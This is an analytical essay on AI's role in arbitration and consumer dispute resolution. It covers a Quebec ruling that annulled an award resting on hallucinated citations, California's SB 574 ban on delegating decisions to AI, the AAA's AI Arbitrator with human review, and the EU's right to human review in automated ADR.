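The second ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties agreed on. Santé Québec objected that the use of AI is not on the statutory list of grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but held that a serious breach of the agreed procedure is on the list and can occur during deliberations. He reasoned that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision because the parties picked that person, writing reasons improves decisions, the arbitrator has a duty to keep deliberations secret, and the public must be able to trust arbitration.

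Santé Québec also argued that the court couldn't find that the arbitrator had used AI without expert evidence. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that the false references had been proved. He also found federal rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications, unpersuasive because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. In this case, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

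In Quebec, a breach of procedure justifies annulment only if it is serious enough, so Sheehan also considered its effect. The invented decisions were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think that an arbitrator who had checked them would have reconsidered. This is more plausible because one side had pointed to another arbitration on the same question that ended differently. Sheehan annulled the award, ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days and awarded costs. Osman has won a new hearing but no money, and the next arbitrator may dismiss the claim for the same reason as the first.

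Sheehan said explicitly that he was not banning AI. An award with wrong references, or one that an arbitrator drafted with AI, could stand if the use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He added that a court hearing an appeal, which can examine the merits, might uphold a decision despite such a breach if the decision was otherwise sound. Oddly, a court that cannot examine the merits may therefore have more reason to set an award aside.

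According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the ruling appears to be the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. Neither *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) nor Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) mentions an appeal.

### How far the ruling reaches

Sheehan's finding depends on two inferences. The first, that AI produced at least the legal analysis, is very likely, because all five authorities were invented. The second, that the arbitrator also let AI decide the case, is less certain. He could have concluded during the half-day hearing that three years was obviously too late, and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. If so, he would have delegated the research and probably the drafting, but not the decision about who won.

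The ruling does not depend on which of these happened. Sheehan treated writing the reasons as part of the job the parties had chosen the arbitrator to do, and the failure to check them as a loss of control over the result. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reads the decision similarly and says delegation goes too far when someone or something else takes over the reasoning and writing. Wolters Kluwer goes further and argues that the award would have stood if the arbitrator had verified his authorities. That seems likely if the arbitrator had also worked through the arguments, but less so if he had only confirmed that five citations were real before signing the award.

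The ruling may also matter outside Quebec, because the ground that succeeded closely resembles grounds in the United Nations model law on arbitration and the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce foreign arbitral awards. According to Wolters Kluwer, courts applying those texts usually require a substantial defect too.

This slightly improves the café owner's poor position. An arbitrator's misreading of her warranty is still no ground for annulment, but if she can show that he copied the misreading from an AI system without opening the contract, she can argue that he never decided her case. That is hard to show, because a misread clause looks the same whether a person or a machine misread it. Invented cases are easy to expose because anyone can look them up, but arbitrators can avoid them by using tools that link each citation to a real database. The rule would then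 catch careless arbitrators but miss those who delegate just as much with better software.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An earlier American case showed how hard it is to prove delegation when there are no fake citations. John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, Valve Corporation's online store, and claimed that Valve's monopoly had raised prices. An arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers in December 2024 and found for Valve. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025), LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He objected to the joint hearing and to the exclusion of an expert report on Valve's market share, and argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by outsourcing his role to AI.

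LaPaglia's contract provided for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give a written decision with reasons, and he argued that this entitled him to a decision by a human being. He compared his situation to a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court annulled an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could tell how far he had influenced the other arbitrators. The comparison is good because a party who receives an AI-assisted award also cannot tell how much the AI influenced the decision.

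The evidence that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI was much weaker than the legal argument against doing so. According to the petition, he mentioned during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but he issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief. The award contained uncited facts that neither side had presented, including a remark that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and the response suggested AI.

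ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because a language model can't reliably tell who wrote a paragraph. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, calls the claim "iffy" partly for this reason. Valve replied that the clerk's query was LaPaglia's only purported evidence, and pointed out that his petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The stray facts are better evidence, though they don't prove that AI was involved. An arbitrator can get a mistaken idea about Roblox from a website, and the parties would be just as unable to respond to it.

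The court did not rule on these questions. On 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case because a federal court can hear this kind of dispute only if it involves more than $75,000, and this one did not. The news service Law360 lists the dismissal as the latest development on its case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation*.

LaPaglia's challenge might have failed even with better evidence. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explains that US courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. He doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. The Quebec case involved five hallucinated citations and no genuine authority, which goes somewhat beyond the situation Horton describes, but an American court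 might well have let that award stand.

### Guidelines from two arbitral institutions

If courts can seldom detect delegation afterwards, arbitrators need guidance before they start. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body, and the AAA with its international division (AAA-ICDR) both tell arbitrators to make the decision themselves, but they differ on how much of the work counts as part of the decision.

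Ciarb's guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters, advises arbitrators not to relinquish their decision-making powers but allows them to use AI to help process information more accurately and efficiently. It also advises them to avoid delegating legal analysis, research, the interpretation of facts and law, and the application of law to facts if doing so could influence a decision. Read literally, this rules out almost all use of AI for legal research, because research that could not influence a decision would be pointless.

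According to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), under the AAA-ICDR's March 2025 guidance arbitrators must retain complete control over the decision and may use AI to support their judgment but not replace it. They should disclose their use of generative AI if it materially affects the process or their reasoning. Bloomberg Government adds that they must check its output against trusted sources, a requirement that the Quebec arbitrator's first citation would not have met.

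The AAA-ICDR has a commercial interest in the more permissive approach, because it also offers the AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards for a person to review, but that does not make the approach wrong. A ban on AI research would be almost impossible to enforce because ordinary search engines and legal databases now include AI, whereas a court can test whether an arbitrator has met a duty to check every source. But "control" is vague, and an arbitrator can claim to have exercised it after a very quick read. Ciarb's list at least identifies the tasks that carry the most danger.

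### California's ban on delegation

California put the principle into a statute with Senate Bill (SB) 574, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed the final version with no votes against. The law firm Mayer Brown describes it as the first US state law aimed specifically at lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI, and quotes the bill's author as wanting decisions "made by people, not algorithms".

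The new section 1282.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced as enacted in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to any generative AI tool. An arbitrator who wants to rely on AI-generated information outside the record must first make "appropriate disclosures" to the parties and, where practical, let them comment. The section leaves the existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence in place. It defines generative AI as a system that can generate synthetic content, such as text or images, that emulates its training data.

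The rule on outside information fits the complaint in LaPaglia's case well. If AI supplies a remark like the one about Roblox, a Californian arbitrator will have to show it to the parties first. But proving where such a remark came from will be as hard as before.

The bill's rules for arbitrators were much longer in January. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes several clauses that legislators later removed. One barred AI from replacing the arbitrator's independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. Another, worded almost like Ciarb's guideline, covered the delegation of any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision. Arbitrators also could not assume that a source existed if the tool could not cite anything they could verify, and they had to take responsibility for every aspect of an award, whether or not AI had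 assisted with the decision.

The deletions make the law's reach harder to judge. Without the clause on tasks, an arbitrator can argue that research and drafting are now allowed as long as he makes the decision himself. But the clause on responsibility, which implied that AI might legitimately assist with the decision-making process, was also deleted. The law still bans delegating "any part" of a process that it doesn't define. As WilmerHale points out, the law also leaves open whether a careful human review can cure the earlier involvement of AI.

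That question matters most for the AI Arbitrator. Reed Smith, a law firm, concluded that arbitrations based in California could not use it under an earlier version of the bill, and an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, predicted that the bill would make it "virtually unusable". Both comments predate the final text, so neither settles what the enacted law allows. The answer depends on whether the decision-making process includes producing a draft award with a proposed winner or begins only when the arbitrator weighs that draft. On the first reading, the ban applies however carefully a person reviews the draft. The words "any part" support that reading, but the removal of the clause on tasks supports the second.

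The definition of AI also leaves a gap. A model that only calculated a 70 per cent chance of success for the café owner would probably fall outside the ban, because it would not produce text or images that emulate its training data. Yet an arbitrator who simply adopted that figure would have delegated more of the decision than one who used a chatbot to improve his wording.

Section 1282.1 specifies no penalty either. A losing party would presumably have to argue that the arbitrator's violation falls under one of the existing grounds for annulment. The section also makes no exception for parties who want AI to decide, so it departs from the Quebec ruling, which rests largely on respect for what the parties agreed.

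Federal law could limit the bill on this last point. The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable and overrides state rules that interfere with them or treat them worse than other contracts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw no conflict, because it regarded the bill as a guideline on AI that does not affect whether claims go to arbitration. That description fits the second rule, on disclosure, better than the first, a flat prohibition. Before the bill passed, Horton warned that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks being overridden, because the US Supreme Court does not let states interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration".

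The risk probably depends on the contract. If the parties agreed on "a neutral arbitrator" and did not mention AI, California is mostly protecting what they expected, and a federal court would have little reason to object. If both parties expressly chose AI, the state is overriding their agreement, which is what the FAA was meant to prevent. California could still argue that a process without a human decision-maker is not arbitration under the FAA. The FAA does not clearly define arbitration, and Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether courts could enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

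### Secretaries and clerks

Arbitrators already have help from people the parties did not choose. Secretaries and clerks summarise files, look up cases and sometimes draft parts of awards. One reply to the view is that, if this help is acceptable, it is hard to see why the same help from software should be delegation.

The Quebec Superior Court accepts much of this. Sheehan wrote that the rule does not stop decision-makers from using researchers and clerks, getting help with translation and citations, or consulting colleagues. Others may even take part in the drafting, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for it and nobody could conclude that someone else had taken over. He also quoted the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which forbid judges to delegate their decisions to a judicial assistant, an administrative assistant or a computer program. An arbitrator who signed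 an award unread would thus break the same rule whether a clerk or a chatbot had written it.

The comparison between a clerk and a language model is weaker on reliability. An arbitrator who has worked with a clerk for three years knows which of her memos need checking, and can ask her why she preferred one case over another. She can describe what she read, but a language model's account of its own work is less dependable. A clerk who invented five authorities would probably lose her job, whereas a model can invent them with no sign that anything is wrong. Her mistakes also stay within one office, while a popular model that tends to misread warranty clauses could repeat the error in hundreds of awards.

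Secrecy is another difference, though a smaller one than Sheehan suggests. He warned that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may later reach other users, which would breach the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret. This is a risk with some public chatbots but not with every system. California's new rule for lawyers is more precise. It lets them enter confidential material if access is limited to themselves and people bound to protect it. An arbitrator who uses a properly restricted system may run no greater risk of a breach than one who uses a clerk.

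In some respects a clerk is a greater risk than a chatbot. She may know one of the lawyers or want a job at his firm, and she may have strong views about landlords or insurers that nobody has asked her to disclose. Section 1282.1 does not mention clerks, so a California arbitrator could ask a clerk for a first analysis of the evidence but might break the law by asking a chatbot for the same thing. If the clerk then used the chatbot herself, the arbitrator might not know.

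The comparison with clerks is therefore an argument against a total ban on AI research and drafting, which the Quebec court did not impose. It does not support letting AI choose the winner, because an arbitrator may not leave that to a clerk either. The comparison is least helpful when a draft is complete and includes the result. An arbitrator who gets such a draft from a clerk can question her about it and see whether she defends it or changes her mind. He has to find most of the reasons to doubt an AI draft himself.

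## The view that AI may draft if a person reviews and signs every decision

Some institutions and lawyers accept a complete AI draft, including the proposed winner, as long as a person reviews and signs every decision before it binds anyone. The AAA-ICDR built its AI Arbitrator on this view. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The AAA-ICDR made it available on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The tool is an AI adviser despite its name, because nothing it produces takes effect until a person signs.

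Frank Rossi, chief operating officer of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), explains why it chose construction disputes for its AI arbitrator in the AAA's December 2025 podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The AAA handles thousands of construction cases a year, hundreds of them on documents only, so it had plenty of briefs and awards to build from. The stakes are low so far, with a limit of 25,000 dollars per claim, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

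### A subcontractor's claim, step by step

Suppose a drywall subcontractor claims 18,000 dollars for extra work on a clinic, and the main contractor replies that nobody approved the work. The subcontractor files online and pays a fee. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the contractor then has ten business days to agree to the AI-led process. If it refuses but the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes ahead as an ordinary arbitration. A contract that names only the AAA's usual rules does not commit the parties to using the AI Arbitrator.

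By opting in, both sides consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case", which a human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. The rules also let a case proceed if the respondent files no response. This presumably applies only to respondents who have already agreed to the process, since the AAA says elsewhere that both parties must opt in, but a contractor that never opened the notice would have an arguable objection.

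Each side then uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The subcontractor has ten business days to file, the contractor has ten to respond, and the subcontractor has ten to reply. There is no hearing, and neither the AI nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. The system summarises each party's submissions, and that party confirms or corrects the summary. The system then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and both sides can comment.

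This check is most useful for catching misreadings. Suppose the subcontractor relies on an email where the site manager wrote "go ahead with the corridor". If the summary describes the email as a question about the corridor, the subcontractor can correct it before the system draws any conclusion. The café owner whose two-year warranty was misread as six months could have caught that error in the same way. In an ordinary arbitration, a party usually learns what the arbitrator misunderstood only from the award, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

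The system also picks the human arbitrator from the national roster of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). She must disclose anything that could raise doubts about her impartiality, and the AAA replaces her if either party objects. According to the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, she edits the system's summaries of the key issues and adds comments on its analysis of each one. The system then drafts an award, and she can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before she signs.

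| What the AI produces | Who checks it | Do the parties see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | That party | Yes |
| Summary of the whole case, with a timeline and key issues | Both parties, then the arbitrator | Yes |
| Analysis of each key issue | The arbitrator | No |
| Draft award | The arbitrator | No |

After the reviewer signs a decision, a party has ten business days to ask her to correct a clerical or arithmetical mistake, but she cannot reconsider who won.

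Published accounts differ on when the arbitrator joins the case. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, places her appointment after the parties have commented on the summaries, whereas the National Law Review places it before the system writes the case summary. The rules set no date for the appointment, but they allow only five business days between the end of the parties' comments and the award, which is hardly enough time to choose an arbitrator, deal with disclosures and objections, and review the case. Most likely, the system picks her once the submissions are in, and her main work begins after the parties have commented. This fits what Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president at the time, said on the podcast: arbitrators step in when the AI agents start reasoning and drafting.

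These details come from the rules of November 2025. The American Arbitration Association has since replaced them with its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026. The main features appear unchanged, because Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) describes the same opt-in, preliminary decision, choice of arbitrator by the system and ten-day cycles under the new rules.

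### Training, fees and claimed savings

The AAA-ICDR (2025) said in September 2025 that it had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, helped to build it, and construction lawyers and arbitrators tested each stage. The system also uses a library of structured legal prompts. It isn't clear from this description whether the developers changed the underlying language model or mainly wrote instructions based on the awards. The difference matters for judging how strongly past awards influence a new draft.

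A claimant pays 2,500 dollars, which covers the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. A counterclaim costs another 2,500 dollars. The AAA refunds the claimant only if the respondent refuses the AI-led process. The fee does not vary with the size of the claim, so it is about 14 per cent of the subcontractor's 18,000-dollar claim but half of a 5,000-dollar claim. The arbitrator can order the loser to pay the fee as part of the award.

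The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also advertises savings, but its published cost figures differ. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) says "early testing" on documents-only construction disputes showed costs at least 35 per cent lower and cases 20 to 25 per cent faster. The product page gives the same range for time but 35 to 45 per cent for cost. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) says the comparison is with traditional documents-only arbitration, which is already fairly quick. The figures therefore don't measure what a party would save compared with a hearing or a lawsuit.

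Other estimates are forecasts. According to Aceris Law, the AAA-ICDR predicts that costs will fall by 30 to 50 per cent and that cases will be 25 to 30 per cent shorter. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, forecasts the same range of cost savings but time savings of 20 to 35 per cent.

The AAA-ICDR has also projected that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). That would be a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice what the AAA found in testing, and it is hard to reconcile with the AAA's own timetable. The timetable allows ten business days for the contractor's first response, thirty for the three submissions and five for the award. The total is 45 business days, or nine weeks, excluding the time the parties need to check the summaries. Either the AAA expects parties to file early, or the projection is in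 business days or is measured from a later date.

All of these numbers appear to come from the AAA, which sells the service. The AI Arbitrator probably saves some time and money on small cases, but nobody outside the AAA has yet measured how much.

### Few takers so far

By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI Arbitrator had not produced any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel. The early savings figures therefore came from tests or projections, not completed disputes.

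The law firm partly blames the need for both sides to agree. They struggle to agree on anything once a dispute has begun, because a contractor that owes money often gains from delay and will distrust any procedure its opponent proposes. The lawyer who wrote the critical article on Mondaq could not recall a dispute in more than twenty years of practice that both parties wanted to arbitrate. Rossi himself doubted that anybody wanted to be the first user, although he said he would frame the first award if it were his. A clause in the original contract would let companies agree before a dispute begins, but they would have to choose AI without knowing what the dispute would be about.

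The AAA does not seem to have published a later count of cases or awards, or how often arbitrators change a draft. The change rate would be the most useful number for judging the approach, but a rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them closely, so it would have to be compared with cases that arbitrators decided without seeing a draft. The AAA allowed John Choi, an academic at Washington University in St. Louis, to test its systems, and McCormack promised in the podcast that a white paper by Choi would help people get comfortable with the process. It would help most if Choi could compare drafts with an arbitrator's independent decisions.

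The AAA had planned to add other industries and larger claims in 2026. In May, the National Law Review named disputes between health insurers and the hospitals or doctors they pay as the next area, because there are many of them and they are often small. The September 2026 overview on Mondaq still mentions only construction disputes.

### The case for a reviewed draft

Defenders of the AI Arbitrator can answer much of the Quebec court's objection to delegation by pointing to consent. Unlike the parties in that case, the subcontractor and the contractor have agreed in writing that AI will make the first attempt at a decision, and they know who will review it, so neither could plausibly claim to have expected an arbitrator who worked alone.

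The two human checks also catch different kinds of error, so together they should do better than either would alone. The parties know the facts best, so they are well placed to notice a misread email or a missing invoice, but they are poor judges of the reasoning because each wants to win. The arbitrator has no stake in the outcome and knows construction law, but she wasn't on the site and might not notice that the system had confused two corridors.

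McCormack adds that having the parties check the summaries is valuable even if they find no errors. In the podcast, she describes the system going through each claim and its evidence and then prompting the party to say whether the summary is correct. She argues that judges with heavy caseloads can never offer this, and that people accept defeat more readily if they feel understood. She may well be right about judges, but confirming an accurate summary shows a party only that the system can restate their argument, not whether anyone gave it weight.

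A named person also answers for the result. According to the AAA's FAQ, the arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before she signs. This responsibility is mostly professional, because the parties agree under the rules that neither she nor the AAA is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the case. An arbitrator who signs carelessly therefore risks her reputation and her place on the roster rather than her money. As Akin notes, the AAA-ICDR's ordinary rules also exclude liability for arbitrators, so users of the AI Arbitrator lose little by comparison.

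Some of the support comes from people who worked on the system. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin recalls that he and other construction lawyers tested its outputs during 2025 and saw the developers act on their comments week after week. He now trusts it, partly because an arbitrator will review and sign every award. His account is useful evidence that practitioners shaped the tool, but he serves on the AAA's construction panel and gives no error rates.

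### How closely the arbitrator has to look

Critics mainly object that nobody has specified how thorough a review must be. The arbitrator "can approve, edit, or rewrite" any part of the draft. The rules require diligence and good faith, but they do not explicitly oblige her to read the submissions, work out her own answer before she sees the draft, or explain why she agrees with it. She might therefore comply by spending twenty minutes on the draft instead of a day on the file. The article on Mondaq raises the questions of what will happen once a high volume of cases becomes routine, and whether experienced arbitrators will want to spend their days checking AI drafts.

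The economics make this worry reasonable. The AAA pays the arbitrator out of a fixed fee of 2,500 dollars. If 1,500 dollars of that went to an arbitrator who normally charged 400 dollars an hour, it would buy less than four hours for the whole case, and every extra hour of checking would reduce the savings that attract users. Rossi said that "we do want to reduce the human touch points, as much as possible" because this makes the process efficient. He also expects that some parties may eventually accept the system's decision with no person involved.

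Some of the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) supporters see the danger as well. At the AAA's 2025 conference, Sarah Reynolds of the law firm Kaplan & Grady warned arbitrators to make sure they were not delegating the decision before they signed off on an AI draft, according to the AAA's conference report, *The Dispute Revolution*.

A losing party would struggle to find out whether that had happened. The contractor never sees the draft, so it cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. It has also agreed not to call her or any AAA employee to testify in a lawsuit about the arbitration. It can ask for copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which of them are confidential. The contractor is also unlikely to find invented citations like those that exposed the arbitrator in Quebec, because the system works from what the parties filed and its drafts cite the record.

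The AAA could settle much of this by keeping each AI draft and showing the parties how the signed award differs from it and how long the arbitrator had the file open. Many arbitrators would object that their deliberations are secret. That objection is weaker than usual here because the AI wrote the first draft, so it isn't part of their deliberations.

### Bias from past awards

Another concern is possible bias in the awards used to train the system. Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* asks which cases the AAA used, who won them, and whether any bias carries over. For example, arbitrators may have tended to reject claims for extra work without a signed change order, even if a site manager had clearly told the subcontractor to go ahead. A system that learned from their awards would probably reject the drywall subcontractor's claim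 too. Its drafts would look normal to anyone who knew the field, because they would follow its usual practice.

According to Akin, the AAA-ICDR claims to have detected and corrected biases in the system. It does not seem to have published what it found or how it tested for bias. The arbitrator may also be less likely to catch bias than other errors, because she comes from the same institution, and often the same professional circle, as the people who wrote the awards used to train the system. If they shared a habit of siding with main contractors, she may share it too, and the draft will confirm what she already thinks.

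Ordinary arbitration has the same biases, so the AI should be compared with a human arbitrator who learned the trade from the same colleagues. But parties can choose an arbitrator with a different background, and two arbitrators will often disagree, whereas a single AI system would apply the same tendency to every decision it drafted. That consistency would also make a bias easier to find, if the AAA let outsiders run the same dispute through the system many times with the parties' roles changed.

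Presentation could also come to matter more. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to write for "AI readability", with clear headings, short position statements and exhibits in logical order, all of which would help human readers too. But if lawyers learn that certain phrases sway the system, clients who can afford those lawyers will gain an advantage unrelated to the facts of the dispute.

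### Whether the workflow can continue in California

Several steps of the AI Arbitrator should be safe from SB 574, California's ban on delegation to generative AI. The summaries restate what the parties filed, and the parties can correct them. Choosing the arbitrator from a roster is the institution's job, so the arbitrator isn't delegating anything if software does it. The analysis of the issues and the draft award are at risk because together they amount to a complete decision awaiting approval.

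The AAA's wording makes its position harder to defend. The rules call the draft stage a "preliminary decision" by the AI, so a contractor that lost could argue that this stage falls under a ban on delegating "any part" of the decision-making process.

The best reply is probably that an arbitrator can delegate only what she already has. The parties and the AAA assigned the preliminary decision to the system before she took up the case, and her task was always to review it. But the same rules appoint her "to hear and decide the case", which suggests that the whole decision is hers. Dechert also describes her as directing the system to generate the legal analysis and the draft, which sounds a lot like delegation. A court could accept either argument, so an award made under the present workflow would be at risk.

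The AAA could reduce the risk considerably by requiring the arbitrator to read the submissions and record her own answer to each key issue before the system analyses it. She already edits the issues at that stage. The system would then write up her decision rather than propose one, and a court would find it much harder to say that she had delegated any judgment. The change would also answer the complaint about the depth of review, but it would give up some of the time and money the AI Arbitrator is supposed to save.

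SB 574's duty to disclose AI-generated information from outside the record should rarely arise, since the AAA's rules limit the system to the parties' submissions. The duty could still cause problems if a draft reflected how arbitrators in 1,500 other cases viewed unapproved work, because neither party has seen those awards.

If the AAA kept the workflow as it is, it could argue that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides the ban when both parties have chosen AI. But somebody would have to pay to litigate that argument, and few people would do so over 18,000 dollars. The rules also let the parties choose an advisory award, which binds nobody and so leaves a court nothing to annul. The ban on delegation might still apply to the arbitrator who signed it.

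### The Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced a tool for use by one party, the Resolution Simulator, on 4 March 2026. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator to produce a simulated decision from that party's submissions. The result is not binding, and the other side need not agree to it or know about it. The AAA's website says the tool is for construction disputes, while the newswire version of the announcement (American Arbitration Association, 2026) adds commercial disputes. Dechert also mentions both types and gives June 2026 as the date of availability.

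The subcontractor could use the simulation tool before filing, to see whether the site manager's email is likely to count as approval. If the simulated decision went against the subcontractor, it might accept 8,000 dollars instead of spending 2,500 dollars on a claim for 18,000. No arbitrator needs to check the result, because the subcontractor can ignore it. In *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), the American Arbitration Association warns against confusing the simulation with the AI Arbitrator, because only the AI Arbitrator leads to an award that a person has issued.

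The simulation's accuracy depends on how well the subcontractor describes the contractor's case. If the contractor holds a later email that cancelled the work, the simulation will not take it into account, and the subcontractor will be too optimistic. If each party ran a simulation on its own documents, both could get favourable results, which would make them less likely to settle. The AAA could help by offering a joint simulation on both sides' documents. This would be close to the advisory award that its rules already allow, but without the arbitrator.

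Quinn Emanuel reports that the AAA hopes a low-stakes trial run will make parties less sceptical about using the AI Arbitrator in a real dispute. It may make some parties more sceptical, because a contractor that has simulated the case and lost has a good reason to refuse consent and insist on an ordinary arbitrator.

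## The view that AI may decide if the parties can ask for human review

Some legislators would let software decide a dispute and bring in a person only if a party asks. eBay's process for unpaid items worked roughly this way. The main legal example is the right to human review in the EU's December 2025 directive on consumer ADR.

The new right is only a few lines long, and how it works depends largely on older rules. The 2025 text amends the European Union's *Directive 2013/11/EU* (2013), which set quality standards for ADR entities and still governs their staff, their deadlines and the effect of their decisions.

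### Notice, review and the reviewer

Suppose the buyer of the washing machine takes her 400-euro claim to an ADR entity whose software reads the file and proposes a refund of 250 euros. Under the amended Article 5(2)(d), the entity must have told her and the trader in advance that it uses automated means in its decision-making. Either of them can then ask for a natural person from the entity to review the outcome. Article 5(2)(e) requires the entity to inform them of this right.

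Advance notice gives the buyer a chance to leave. When the procedure ends in a proposal, the 2013 directive lets her withdraw at any stage if she is dissatisfied with how it operates. When the entity can impose a solution, that solution binds her only if she knew beforehand that it would be binding and specifically accepted this. But she has no right to stay in the procedure and have a person decide her case from the start. The 2025 directive lets her choose a non-digital procedure, though an entity could probably still scan her letter and run it through the same software.

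The adopted article requires ADR entities to give notice only of the "use" of automated means. One sentence on the complaint form might be enough, and it wouldn't tell the buyer whether software had sorted her documents or decided her case. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a May 2025 table comparing the institutions' negotiating positions, shows that the Council wanted ADR entities to explain the nature, role and potential risks of those means, except for high-risk systems under the AI Act.

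The final text improves on the Council's draft in one respect, because the duty to give notice now also covers high-risk systems. Kaztaridou (2025), in *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution*, described the duty as limited to systems outside the high-risk class, but she wrote before the directive was final.

The reviewer must meet the same standards as anyone else in charge of an ADR procedure. Under Article 6(1), she needs knowledge and skills in resolving consumer disputes and a general understanding of law, including private international law for cross-border disputes. Her term of office must be long enough to protect her independence, and the ADR entity may not remove her without just cause. She takes no instructions from either party, her pay may not depend on the outcome, and she must disclose conflicts of interest.

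These standards protect the buyer much less against a reviewer who favours the software than against one who favours the trader. Article 6(1) doesn't require the reviewer to know how the system works or where it tends to go wrong, although ADR entities must now provide the training their staff need, and a national authority could insist that this include training on the software. A reviewer who knows consumer law would notice that a proposal fails to apply the presumption about defects in the first year, but might not notice that the system routinely gives too little weight to photographs.

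The reviewer need not be new to the case either. The directive requires only a person "from the ADR entity", and the 2013 rules expressly provide for entities that consist of a single person. In such an entity, the reviewer must be the person who was already responsible for the case. In a larger one, a case handler who accepted the software's suggestion could apparently review her own decision, unless national law requires a colleague to do it.

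### Which automated steps count

Recital 21 of the directive defines the decision-making process broadly, to include refusals to deal with a dispute. Their inclusion matters because a refusal ends the procedure before anyone has looked at the merits.

ADR entities may refuse cases on several grounds if national law permits. Some can be applied almost mechanically, such as a claim falling below a set value or the consumer missing the entity's time limit, which must be at least a year from her complaint to the trader. Others take judgment, especially the ground that a dispute is "frivolous or vexatious." If software labeled the buyer's claim that way because she had written three angry paragraphs about the drum, it would be making a decision in the recital's sense. The entity would also owe both sides a reasoned explanation within three weeks of receiving the file.

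However, Article 5(2)(d) gives a right to review of "the outcome of the ADR procedure", and an entity could argue that a case it refused to take had no outcome. The recital supports the opposite reading, because it treats refusals as part of the same process and attaches the right of review to that process. I expect a court would follow the recital, but national legislators could remove the doubt by mentioning refusals explicitly.

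The exception for purely administrative or technical tasks clearly covers sending an acknowledgement or assigning a case number, but translation is harder to classify. The directive promotes machine translation for cross-border disputes, but a mistranslated email could influence the outcome by making the buyer appear to admit that she overloaded the machine. An entity that treated the translation tool as purely technical would not have told her about it, so she would not know that she could ask for a review.

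The right also covers automated means other than AI. The Council's draft recital gave rule-based algorithms and decision trees as examples of automated means that can carry risks of bias and opacity. The adopted recital dropped the examples but kept the broad term, so the parties would also have a right to review if their case were decided by a simple program that rejects every claim below 50 euros. This makes sense for the buyer, who loses as much when a crude program gets her case wrong as when an AI does.

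### Whether software may decide alone

The European Commission's proposal of October 2023 offered review only if the procedure "was carried out by automated means". An ADR entity could have avoided that rule by having an employee click "approve" on each result. The Council of the European Union proposed the broader rule that became law, which allows review if automated means were used at all in the decision-making process. An employee's approval therefore doesn't remove the right to review, however carefully the employee read the file.

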